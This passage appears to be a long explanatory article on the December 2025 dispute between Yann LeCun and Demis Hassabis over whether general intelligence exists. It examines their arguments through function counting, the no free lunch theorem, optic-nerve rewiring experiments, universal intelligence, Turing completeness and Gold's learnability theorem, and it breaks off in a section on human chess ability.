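# The LeCun–Hassabis exchange of December 2025 over whether general intelligence exists

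## What did LeCun and Hassabis say to each other in December 2025?

In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun had said on a podcast that it does not, because human intelligence, the usual model for it, is highly specialized. Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was wrong, and LeCun replied the same day.

The exchange consisted of part of a podcast and two posts. It drew attention because several of the largest AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most often means a machine that can do any cognitive task a human can. A news report carried by Euronext defines AGI more loosely, as the state in which computers "in essence become as smart as humans". Both definitions compare machines with humans. If human intelligence is not general, then "general" is the wrong word for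 such a machine, even if someone builds one.

### The two men and their posts

LeCun helped develop deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and is best known for convolutional networks, a design that became standard for recognizing images. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to direct its AI research laboratory and was its chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, according to Dartmouth's short biography, *Yann LeCun*. When he recorded the podcast, he was leaving Meta to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), where he is now executive chairman. He is also a professor at New York University.

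Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought, and in December 2025 he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. He shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold2, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In his post about the prize, which the X analytics site SuperX reproduces, he called AGI "the original and enduring goal" behind DeepMind's founding. LeCun was therefore objecting, at the least, to the name of the goal that Hassabis had made his life's work.

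On 5 August 2026, Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the unit, as Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the change formalized Hassabis's existing shift away from day-to-day management.

### An objection older than the podcast

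LeCun had been complaining about the term for years. Choe (2022), in *AGI vs. Human-Level AI*, quoted a Facebook post in which LeCun listed what he considered obvious facts about AI. Item zero was that "there is no such thing as AGI", because "even humans are specialized". Item one was that researchers were making some progress towards human-level AI. He evidently saw no tension between the two. A 2019 interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, already has a chapter on specialization.

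LeCun gave his fullest early explanation of his objection to the term AGI in a talk in Paris in February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed. He said his group at Meta called its goal Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) and did not like the term AGI, "the reason being that human intelligence is actually quite specialized". The group pronounced AMI as "ami", the French word for friend.

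Along with the new name, LeCun set out a research programme. He wanted systems that learn world models from sensory input, meaning internal models of how the world works that let a system predict the effects of its actions. He also wanted them to have lasting memory, to reason, to plan towards an objective, and to be controllable by design. In August 2025 Kenny Easwaran, a reader of the transcript, remarked that the teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were aiming for AGI, while those at Meta and Anthropic did not think the term meaningful. Easwaran's division is rough, but it shows that whole laboratories already disagreed over the word some months before the two men argued about it on X. When LeCun left Meta, he kept the name AMI for the company.

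### The podcast, 15 December

*EP20* (2025), an episode of Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Allen Roush's podcast The Information Bottleneck, came out on Monday 15 December. Most of the nearly two-hour episode concerns LeCun's case against large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as a route to human-level machines. Only a small part of it is about general intelligence.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes LeCun as saying, "There is no such thing as general intelligence". His first reason was that the concept makes no sense "because it's really designed to designate human-level intelligence".

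His second reason was that evolution fitted people to handle the physical world and deal with other people, which they do very well, but they can do poorly at other tasks. His example was chess, which humans are bad at and machines play much better.

People do not feel specialized, and LeCun's explanation was that "we think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion". Anyone who tries to list the problems a human mind can't handle can include only problems a human mind can conceive of. The list omits the rest, so it looks short and the mind looks general.

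LeCun's point about illusion explains why a specialized creature might think it is general, but it isn't evidence that humans are specialized, because a truly general mind would also find no gaps in itself. The evidence has to come from the second step of his argument, or from a separate argument about how many problems are beyond human reach, which LeCun gave a week later. Someone could also respond to the first step by accepting everything he says about evolution but still refusing to use "general" to mean "human-level", which is roughly what Hassabis did.

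### From the clip to Hassabis's post, 16 to 22 December

Most people saw a shorter version of the argument. On 16 December an X user named Haider posted a clip from the podcast with a four-line caption, which is preserved on SuperX. According to the caption, LeCun said that human intelligence is "super-specialized for the physical world" and that people seem general only because they "can't imagine the problems we're blind to". The second phrase is Haider's paraphrase, and a fair one, though it has often been quoted as LeCun's own words. Haider left out LeCun's opening complaint that people use "general" as a synonym for "human-level". Someone who read only the caption would have seen a flat denial that humans have general intelligence, and would not have known that LeCun was partly objecting to how people use the word.

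Hassabis quoted this caption in his reply, posted at 13:36 UTC on Monday 22 December. He probably knew more of what LeCun had said than the caption, since he mentions LeCun's remarks on chess players and the caption has nothing about chess. About thirty hours later, his post had 11.6 million views.

Hassabis's post begins, "Yann is just plain incorrect here, he's confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence." Hassabis did not define universal intelligence. Its best-known technical meaning comes from Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, who proposed a measure of how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more. His argument doesn't depend on that definition. A universal intelligence would be good at everything, and nobody thinks humans are. Hassabis implies that showing humans are bad at some things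 therefore refutes a claim nobody made.

Hassabis also called brains "the most exquisite and complex phenomena we know of" and "in fact extremely general". But he conceded that a finite system must always have "some degree of specialisation around the target distribution that is being learnt", because of the no free lunch theorem, under which no learning method is best on average over all possible problems. The target distribution is the range of cases the system has to deal with, which for a brain is something like the world its owner lives in.

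Hassabis conceded more here than the tone of his post suggests. LeCun had said that humans are specialized, and Hassabis agreed that every practical learner is, to a degree. But he denied that this counts against generality, because generality depends on what a system's architecture could learn "in theory, in the Turing Machine sense". A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure, and "computable" problems are those it can solve. On Hassabis's account, a general system has an architecture "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)".

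He then gave two examples: "The human brain (and AI foundation models) are approximate Turing Machines." Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, such as the language models behind Gemini and ChatGPT. Brains and computers are only approximate Turing machines because they lack the idealized machine's unlimited memory. By including foundation models, Hassabis made his definition cover the kind of system his own company builds, which LeCun had spent much of the podcast dismissing as a dead end.

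Hassabis ended his post with chess, which LeCun had used to show human weakness. Hassabis found it more telling that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

### LeCun's reply and Musk's post, 22 December

LeCun answered on X the same day, in a milder tone than either of them had used so far. He wrote that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary". He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level" because humans are extremely specialized, a point that Haider's caption had left out.

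LeCun then turned to the Turing machine. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that he granted that the brain is in theory Turing complete, meaning it can run any program a Turing machine can, but held that it is very inefficient at most computational problems when time and memory are limited. LeCun's standard is efficiency under limited resources. He also calculated, starting from the number of fibres in the optic nerve, that a brain can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

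LeCun's reply contradicts very little of what Hassabis had written. LeCun accepted something close to Hassabis's claim that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data, and Hassabis had already agreed that real brains are specialized to some degree. They disagree about which of these facts should decide whether a mind is called general, and about how specialized brains are. The second question isn't one of vocabulary, which may be why LeCun called the disagreement only "largely" one of vocabulary.

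Elon Musk, who owns X, shared Hassabis's post on 22 December with the comment "Demis is right". He gave no argument, but many news outlets based their headlines on his post.

### What they did not disagree about

Some of the coverage misstated what LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about. *AI titans Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun clash over meaning of 'general intelligence'*, a news report, wrongly said that they had also clashed over "whether artificial intelligence can ever match human capabilities". Benzinga framed the debate as being about whether AGI is "an achievable goal or a misleading label", but it could be both. LeCun thinks that the label is misleading and that machines will reach the level people use it to describe.

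In the same podcast episode, after rejecting "general intelligence", LeCun turned to the question he thought worth asking, whether machines will be as good as humans in all the domains where humans are good. His answer was "absolutely yes". He gave five to ten years as the most optimistic case, and perhaps twenty or more if the work runs into unforeseen obstacles. LeCun (2024) had already written, in slides for a Harvard lecture that March, that machines will eventually "surpass human intelligence in all domains", and that people should welcome it. Such a machine would meet the usual definition of AGI given above, though LeCun calls it human-level AI.

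Elsewhere in the episode LeCun called "all those people bloviating about AGI in a year or two" completely delusional, which a listener could mistake for a denial that AGI will ever come. He was objecting to the date and to the belief that larger language models will be enough to meet it. He thinks the hardest part of the problem is getting a machine to the level of a dog.

LeCun and Hassabis were closer on timelines than their tone suggests, at least that winter. Hassabis had earlier put the chance of AGI within five years at about 50%, a much more cautious estimate than the forecasts LeCun was mocking. Five years was also the near end of LeCun's own optimistic range, though LeCun considered that range the best case rather than an even bet. A month after the exchange, both spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Fortune (2026) reported that each said, in separate remarks, that large language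 models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and quoted Hassabis as saying that current systems were "nowhere near" it.

Hassabis soon shortened his estimate. In his August 2026 message to employees, he wrote that he had worked towards AGI all his life and now felt it was "close at hand". LeCun's most optimistic estimate, counted from the date of the podcast, begins at the end of 2030.

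## Does counting possible functions show that humans are specialized?

LeCun used a calculation about the optic nerve to try to show that humans are specialized, regardless of anyone's choice of words. He compared the number of yes-or-no tasks that a visual system could face with the number that a brain could represent. His arithmetic is right, but it gives much the same answer for any physical object, so it can't single out humans. He gave a better argument, about scrambling the optic nerve, in an interview six years earlier.

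### From two bits to a million fibres

A Boolean function is a rule that assigns yes or no to every possible string of input bits. Two bits can form four strings: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each of the four can be assigned either answer, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. One of them is AND, which gives yes only for 11. Three bits can form eight strings, which allows 2^8 = 256 functions. In general, n bits can form 2^n strings and allow 2^(2^n) functions.

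| Input bits | Possible inputs | Possible functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 9 | 512 | about 10^154 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 | about 2^(10^301,030) |

With only nine bits, there are already far more functions than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80).

LeCun started from the roughly one million nerve fibres that leave each eye. He assumed for simplicity that a fibre is either active or inactive, so the brain receives a million bits at a time. Recognizing a particular pattern in those bits is then a Boolean function, because the pattern is either there or not. He had already used this argument in a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, where he called it "quasi-mathematical". There he gave the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which is the number of possible inputs. His post on X has the right figure,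 2^(2^1,000,000).

The other side of the comparison was the brain's storage. He took the brain to have about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and concluded that it can represent at most 2^(3.2×10^15) functions. This is because a system with k bits of adjustable settings has 2^k possible settings, and each setting computes one function. His total of 3.2×10^15 bits works out to 32 bits per synapse.

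LeCun probably allows more bits per synapse than its strength requires. According to the Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought*, a research team inferred from measurements that synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, which corresponds to about 4.7 bits. His number of synapses is a little low, since AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. Someone could also object that a full description of a brain has to include which neurons connect to which, and picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits for each synapse. These corrections might raise the brain's total from around 10^15 bits to around 10^16, which doesn't affect LeCun's conclusion because he is comparing it with 10^301,030.

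### A limit on everything physical

To store one arbitrary function of a million bits, a system needs one bit for each possible input, or about 10^301,030 bits. If every atom in the observable universe stored a bit, the total would be only about 10^80. The problem also arises for inputs much smaller than the optic nerve's. A black-and-white picture 17 dots wide and 17 dots high can take about 10^87 forms, so no physical system could store an arbitrary function even of pictures that small.

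Compression doesn't help, because a short description of a function is itself a string of bits, and there are far fewer short strings than functions. Fewer than one function in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than its full table of answers.

So the count rules out generality over all functions for every system, including humans. LeCun could reply that this is his point, and that if nothing can be general, people should stop using the word. The argument does support that conclusion. But in the Fridman interview he drew a conclusion about people in particular, that "we are ridiculously specialized". A worm, a person and a computer the size of a planet all score practically zero on his measure, so it doesn't help decide whether people are more specialized than anything else.

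Almost all of the functions in the count are patternless tables. Someone could make a typical one by tossing a coin for every possible picture and writing down the results. The answer might be yes for a picture of a cat and no for the same picture with one dot changed. A person who looked at ten new pictures a second for eighty years would see about 2.5 × 10^10 of them, and learning the answers for all of those wouldn't help with the next one. It's hard to see why anyone would need to learn such a function.

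*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) repeats the claim that humans can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions. But the goal that LeCun and his co-authors propose for AI includes tasks outside the human domain only if those tasks have utility, and they explain that they added this condition to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks. They don't define "utility". If useless tasks don't count against a machine, though, they shouldn't count against people either, and nobody knows what share of the remaining tasks humans can manage.

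### The no free lunch theorem

The no free lunch theorem also assumes that every possible function counts equally. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, one for optimization in 1997.

An example with three input bits shows why no learner does better than any other on average. Suppose a learner has seen the right answers for six of the eight possible inputs, and all six fit the rule that the answer is yes only when the first bit is 1. It must now predict the answers for the remaining inputs, 011 and 111, which have four possible combinations. A sensible learner follows the rule and predicts no for 011 and yes for 111. A contrarian learner assumes the rule is about to fail and predicts the opposite.

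| True answers for 011 and 111 | Sensible learner | Contrarian learner |
|---|---|---|
| no, no | 1 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |
| no, yes | 2 of 2 right | 0 of 2 right |
| yes, no | 0 of 2 right | 2 of 2 right |
| yes, yes | 1 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

If all four continuations are equally likely, the six known answers carry no information about the other two. Every method of prediction, including tossing a coin, then gets an average of 50% of those two right.

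Now suppose instead that the continuation that fits the rule has a 70% chance, and the other three have 10% each. The sensible learner then gets 80% right on average, and the contrarian gets 20%. In a world where patterns tend to continue, some learners do better than others across a great many problems. The theorem still holds, but its average includes all the worlds, unlike ours, where patterns don't continue.

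Hassabis conceded in his post that under the theorem any finite system must be somewhat specialized, but he took generality to mean what an architecture could learn in principle, given enough time, memory and data. With enough data, the theorem no longer applies, because it is about predicting answers that a learner hasn't seen. A learner that has seen all eight answers in the toy case has nothing left to predict. With a million input bits, seeing every answer would take about 10^301,030 examples, so this works only in principle, which is all that Hassabis's view of generality requires.

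He could have given a second reason, which doesn't need unlimited data. The theorem doesn't specify how narrow a learner has to be. A learner that does well only where nearby things tend to be alike and the same causes tend to have the same effects is specialized in the theorem's sense, but it would cover nearly everything that people have ever wanted to learn. "Some degree of specialisation" could therefore mean very little in practice, or a great deal. Neither the count nor the theorem can settle which it is for humans. Settling it would take a structured task that another system could learn but people can't.

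Chess, LeCun's example on the podcast, comes close, though people can at least learn it. The Decoder quotes him as saying that humans lack the memory and speed to explore the tree of possible moves. His argument about the optic nerve is more interesting because it concerns something humans are extremely good at.

### Scrambling the optic nerve

In the Fridman interview, just before he counted functions, LeCun imagined playing "a pretty nasty trick" on someone by cutting their optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles its million fibres. The shuffle is random but fixed, so each point on the retina always sends its signal to the same wrong place. No information is lost, because anyone who knew the shuffle could undo it. LeCun said there was "no way in hell" that the visual cortex would learn to see as well as it normally does, even if he did this to an infant.

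LeCun's reason was that neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly with others close by. This wiring suits an input where neighbouring points in the world arrive at neighbouring places in the brain. After the shuffle, two points on the edge of the same cup might arrive far apart, at neurons with no direct connection. LeCun compared this wiring to a convolutional network, which also combines nearby points first. He described the dependence on "the locality of the real world" as specialization.

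The scrambled task avoids the main objection to the count because it isn't a patternless table. A shuffle of a million fibres takes about 18.5 million bits to describe, or a little over two megabytes. By LeCun's estimate, the brain could store that description more than a hundred million times. If people couldn't learn to see with the fibres shuffled, the reason would be how their brains are built, not a lack of storage.

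A neural network can handle the shuffle if it connects every input to every unit in its first layer. It learns exactly as well from scrambled pictures as from normal ones, because the order of its inputs makes no difference, but it does worse than a convolutional network on ordinary pictures. Both tasks have structure, so this trade-off is much closer to what people usually mean by specialization than a comparison with random tables is.

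A program can even work out how to undo a shuffle. Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, using images whose pixels had been rearranged in a fixed but unknown way. Originally neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so a program can look for pairs that vary together and place them side by side. About a thousand images were enough to recover the approximate relative positions of about a thousand pixels. The optic nerve has a thousand times as many fibres, but a baby also sees far more than a thousand images. The brain would therefore receive the information needed to unscramble the signal, but LeCun claims that the cortex lacks the long-range connections to use it.

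### What rewired brains can and can't learn

LeCun's trick is a thought experiment, so the evidence has to come from milder changes to the brain's input. Some people read that evidence as showing that the brain is hardly specialized at all. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, for example, describes the brain as a biological universal learning machine, and contrasts this with the idea, popular in evolutionary psychology, that the brain evolved many separate modules.

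Experiments on ferrets support this view. In newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur's group removed the normal inputs to the part of the thalamus that relays sound, and fibres from the retina grew into it instead. The auditory cortex then received signals from the eye. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) found that it developed cells tuned to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does, though their arrangement was less orderly. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) showed that the animals could use these signals. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights, not the one they had learned for sounds. But the rewired pathway gave them less detailed vision than the normal one does.

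So auditory cortex can learn to handle sight, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks evolution fixed each area's job in advance. It is less of a problem for LeCun, because the fibres from the retina kept much of their order as they grew into the auditory pathway. Neighbouring points still arrived near each other, and the auditory cortex formed a map of visual space. Even with this ordered input, the rewired pathway fell short of normal vision.

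Experiments with inverting goggles are similar. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore a lens that turned the world upside down, and within about a week he could move around and handle things fairly well. *The Myth of Upright Vision* (Linden et al., 1999) reports a repeat of the test with four people for six to ten days. All four quickly learned to act correctly, but none reported that the world looked upright again. Inverting a picture rearranges its points, as LeCun's shuffle does, but in a very simple way that lets every point keep its neighbours.

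Sensory substitution goes further by sending information through a different sense. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues (1969) seated blind people in a chair whose back held a 20-by-20 grid of small vibrating points connected to a camera. With training, the participants learned to recognize objects from the pattern on their skin. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for this, but the grid, too, preserved the layout of the picture.

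Goldfeder and colleagues give echolocation as an example of something animals do that humans can't do at a high level. Bats are much better at it than humans, so the example is correct as stated, but echolocation isn't wholly beyond humans. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011) found activity in the visual cortex of two such people as they listened to recordings of their echoes.

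Older evidence also supports LeCun, though it comes from amphibians. In the 1940s Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of newts and frogs by 180 degrees. The animals then struck in the wrong direction when they saw food, and they never learned to correct the mistake. Humans adapt much better to goggles that rearrange what they see, which suggests that this ability varies a lot between species and that humans are towards the general end by this standard.

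None of these experiments breaks up the neighbourhoods, so none tests LeCun's prediction directly. His careful version of it, that vision wouldn't reach the same quality, is probably right. That would show that the visual cortex is specialized for a world in which neighbouring points belong together, which describes the whole visible world at every scale people have examined. Hassabis could accept this argument and call locality part of the "target distribution" he had already conceded.

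### Blind spots, heat and entropy

Fridman wasn't fully persuaded and said that the brain seems impressively adaptable. LeCun answered with the argument about illusion that he would repeat on the 2025 podcast, and gave heat as an example of what people miss.

LeCun was thinking of a container of gas. A physicist can describe it with three numbers, its pressure, volume and temperature, which are related by a simple equation. A complete description would include the position and momentum of every molecule, which takes around 10^23 numbers for a litre of air. Entropy measures how much information the short description leaves out. LeCun suggested that there could be "some very strong structure" in how the molecules move that people aren't equipped to perceive, so they feel only warmth.

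He is right about how much the short description omits, and that apparent disorder can hide order. The physicist Erwin Hahn found an example in 1950, when he used a radio pulse to set atomic nuclei in a magnetic field turning in step. Their combined signal faded as they drifted out of step, and the order seemed lost. A second pulse made the nuclei drift back into step, and the signal returned.

But Hahn's discovery counts against the claim that people can't notice what they are blind to. He found the hidden order with a radio transmitter and some mathematics, though nobody can perceive atomic nuclei. Nobody can see a molecule move either, yet nineteenth-century physicists worked out how molecular speeds are distributed in a gas, and others later confirmed it by measurement. People have no sense for radio waves or magnetic fields, but they have discovered both and use them every day. People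 can also think about things their visual cortex can't learn, as LeCun's own example shows. He described the scrambled optic nerve in a few sentences, and Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues wrote a program that solves a small version of it.

LeCun can fairly respond that instruments work by translating. An infrared camera produces a picture in visible colours, and a physicist's equation replaces 10^23 numbers with three. Both turn something foreign into a form that suits a human mind, and they succeed only where such a translation exists. Where none does, people tend to call what is left noise and stop looking. Instruments and mathematics show that humans can extend their range far beyond what evolution provided, but not how much they still miss.

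People may still be able to imagine structure that they can't detect. Modern ciphers turn a message into a string of bits that looks random, although a short key is enough to recover the message. Their designers aim to make the hidden structure impossible for a person or a computer to detect in any reasonable amount of time without that key. Yet people can say exactly what the structure is and why they can't see it.

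## Does being an approximate Turing machine make a mind general?

Hassabis could accept LeCun's count and still call brains general, because he defines generality by what a system could learn, not how many functions it can store. He supported this view by describing brains and foundation models as approximate Turing machines. Loosely speaking they are, but so are very simple devices that nobody considers intelligent, and a system that can run any program can't necessarily learn any function. His better evidence is what people have learned and invented, including chess.

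### Universal intelligence

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which has a precise definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to people, flies and chatbots alike, and proposed this one:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
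| π | The agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes |
| μ | An environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | All environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| K(μ) | The Kolmogorov complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit |
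| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, between 0 and 1 |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter illustrated it with a test question about what number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Some economists and statisticians may think this step needs more justification. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

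Legg and Hutter used the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of an agent with a very low score. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits. An agent that plays chess perfectly but earns no reward elsewhere then scores 2^(−1000). An agent that collects a tenth of the reward in a single 10-bit environment scores far more, about 0.0001. Legg and Hutter concluded that even a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards has more universal intelligence than Deep Blue.

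So universal intelligence comes in degrees, and an agent can have a fair amount of it without being good at everything. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer can run. Nobody can calculate exact scores for real agents, because no program can compute K for every environment, so Legg and Veness looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure length. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a strange enough choice of language can put almost any agent near the top.

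When Legg and Hutter defined universal intelligence, they didn't know how people would score on it. They expected humans to do well in extremely simple environments, but wrote in the same paper that much of the brain is set up to process input from the human senses "and thus is quite specialised". Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had therefore made LeCun's point eighteen years before the exchange.

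### Did LeCun confuse the two?

LeCun's count of functions gives every function equal weight, while Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence gives each patternless function almost none. A typical function of a million bits can't be compressed, so an environment built around it has a weight of roughly 2^(−10^301,030). These functions are so numerous that together they still have some weight. But on average no agent can predict their unseen values better than chance, so they add little to the difference between agents' scores. Legg and Hutter also used the unequal weights to answer critics who thought the no free lunch theorem made universal intelligence impossible.

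So if Hassabis meant the technical measure of universal intelligence, his charge doesn't fit LeCun's count. It fits better if he only meant being good at everything. In any case, LeCun posted the count after Hassabis made the charge. On the podcast, LeCun mainly complained that people say "general" when they mean "human-level", and that complaint has nothing to do with universal intelligence. His remark about chess is closer to the mistake Hassabis described, because being bad at chess counts against a mind being general only if a general mind has to be good at everything.

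LeCun gave a fuller answer in 2026 with Goldfeder and other colleagues. They denied conflating the terms and said that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They took Hassabis's kind to be the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources, and argued that real people lack it because their finite memory, time and attention let them handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". But Hassabis's definition explicitly sets those limits aside, so the limits don't show that humans fail to meet it, though they are a reason to prefer another definition.

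They also wrote that Legg and Hutter spoke of universal intelligence because human intelligence is "far too limited". But Legg and Hutter used those words to describe the practice of calling a machine intelligent only when it resembles a human.

### How little Turing completeness takes

In a 1936 paper, Alan Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating by reading and writing symbols on paper according to fixed rules, and kept only what the calculation needed. People should therefore be able to do what such a machine does. LeCun agreed in his reply that a properly trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing complete.

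But a simple microprocessor with unlimited memory can also carry out any computation. An even simpler example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so the whole rule is a list of results for eight possible cases. Matthew Cook proved that, with the right starting pattern, Rule 110 can carry out any computation, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

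If Turing completeness were enough for generality, a Turing-complete cellular automaton would be as general as a person. LeCun made the similar point that a theoretical ability can be useless in practice, using neural networks as his example. A two-layer network can in theory approximate practically any function, but for most interesting functions it would need an impractical number of units, so engineers use more layers.

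Hassabis could reply that he never said Turing completeness was enough for generality. He said that a general architecture can *learn* anything computable, and Rule 110 doesn't learn anything unless someone sets up a starting pattern that does. This is a fair reply, but it means his argument depends on a claim about learning rather than on the comparison to a Turing machine.

### Running a program and learning a function

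A Turing complete system can run any program, much as a person can follow written instructions for long division. Learning a function is much harder, like working out how to do long division from a page of solved examples. Neither LeCun nor Hassabis discussed whether a Turing complete system could learn any function, but there is a theorem about this.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold described a kind of learning called identification in the limit, which Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) survey in *Learning Recursive Functions*. A learner sees the values of an unknown function one at a time and, after each value, guesses a program that computes the function. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct program for good, even if it can't tell that it has. The learner can have as much time, memory and data as it needs, so this model fits Hassabis's conditions well.

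Gold proved that no computable learner can succeed with every computable function. The idea of the proof is to build a function that keeps changing the learner's mind:

1. Start with any few values. Continuing them with 0s forever gives one computable function, and continuing them with 1s forever gives another.
2. A learner that could identify both would have to end up with different programs for them. At least one of the continuations must therefore make it abandon its current guess.
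3. Try longer and longer continuations on the learner until its guess changes. Keep the values that changed it, and repeat from there.

This procedure produces a computable function, because a computer could follow it step by step. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never identifies the function.

Everything a Turing machine does is computable, so Gold's result also applies to brains if they are approximate Turing machines. No single brain of this kind could learn literally "anything computable" from examples, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Each computable function can still be learned by some learner, if only one that always guesses that function.

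Some weaker versions of Hassabis's claim still hold. If learning includes being taught, a person with enough paper can carry out any program that someone else supplies, but this only restates Turing completeness. A more interesting version restricts the functions to be learned. Suppose a computer can produce a list of programs that always give an answer. A learner can go down the list, crossing off each program that conflicts with the data, and will eventually reach a correct one if the list contains any. The list can't include every computable function, because adding 1 to the first function's first value, the second function's second value, and so on gives a computable function that differs from every function on the list. But it can include every function that a computer can calculate within some generous time limit, which would cover practically any calculation people care about.

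In a conversation published as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis said that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, but a few sentences later he spoke of its "potential to learn almost anything". Gold's theorem is compatible with "almost anything". But a learner that went down a list of programs, shortest first, might have to reject about 2^1000 of them before it reached one that was 1,000 bits long. Hassabis's "enough time" would then be far longer than the age of the universe, and LeCun could repeat that such an ability is useless in practice.

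### What "approximate" means for models and brains

A device with fixed memory has a finite number of possible states, so it can't, for instance, check whether arbitrarily long strings read the same backwards. People and computers get around this by adding storage, such as paper or another disk.

Several papers claim to prove that transformers, the design behind most large language models, are Turing complete. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, examined what those proofs assume. A real model has a fixed context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and stores its numbers with fixed precision. The proofs usually let the window or precision grow with the length of the problem, so they describe a series of larger and larger models rather than a single model that someone could use.

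For a single fixed model, Cui and colleagues found that the answer depends on what happens to text that doesn't fit in the window:

| How the system handles long text | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| It replaces older text with a short summary | No more than a machine with a fixed amount of memory |
| It reads from the front of a queue and adds each new token to the back | As much as a machine whose memory grows in proportion to the input |
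| It reads from and writes to an outside memory | Anything a Turing machine can |

Summarizing, which several coding assistants use, is the weakest of the three methods. A system that relied on it alone couldn't check the addition of arbitrarily long numbers. With the queue, a model that processes only two tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time can match a machine with proportional memory. If the surrounding software can run ordinary computer programs, the whole system is Turing complete regardless of the model.

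Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They proved that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even if it writes out its working. One reason is that the numbers it uses to track positions eventually repeat. But they also showed that, for any Turing machine, a matching agent can be built from transformers, a memory and some simple tools.

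So Hassabis's description of foundation models is accurate if the model has an outside memory, much as LeCun's description of people is accurate if they have paper. That doesn't mean the model can learn whatever it could be built to compute. Cui and colleagues themselves note that Turing completeness doesn't determine whether a model can acquire a solution or use it reliably.

LeCun's position appears to have changed. In December 2025 he said that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper was clearly Turing complete. Goldfeder and colleagues then called it "far from an obvious fact" that human brains are even approximately Turing complete. The two statements are compatible if the second is about brains without pen and paper. Most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but can do it easily on paper. Goldfeder and colleagues didn't draw this distinction, however, so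 they may have been more doubtful than LeCun was in December.

Hassabis seems willing to count tools as part of human generality. In the conversation with Manyika, he said that people's ability to make tools and machines adds to what their brains can learn. Counting tools makes his claim more plausible, but the claim is then about people together with their notebooks, instruments and computers, while LeCun's argument about the optic nerve was about the brain itself.

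### Are humans good at chess?

LeCun said of human chess, "We suck", and the size of the search shows why. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves. Looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering about 1.5 million sequences, and looking eight ahead means considering about two trillion. Deep Blue could examine around 200 million positions a second.

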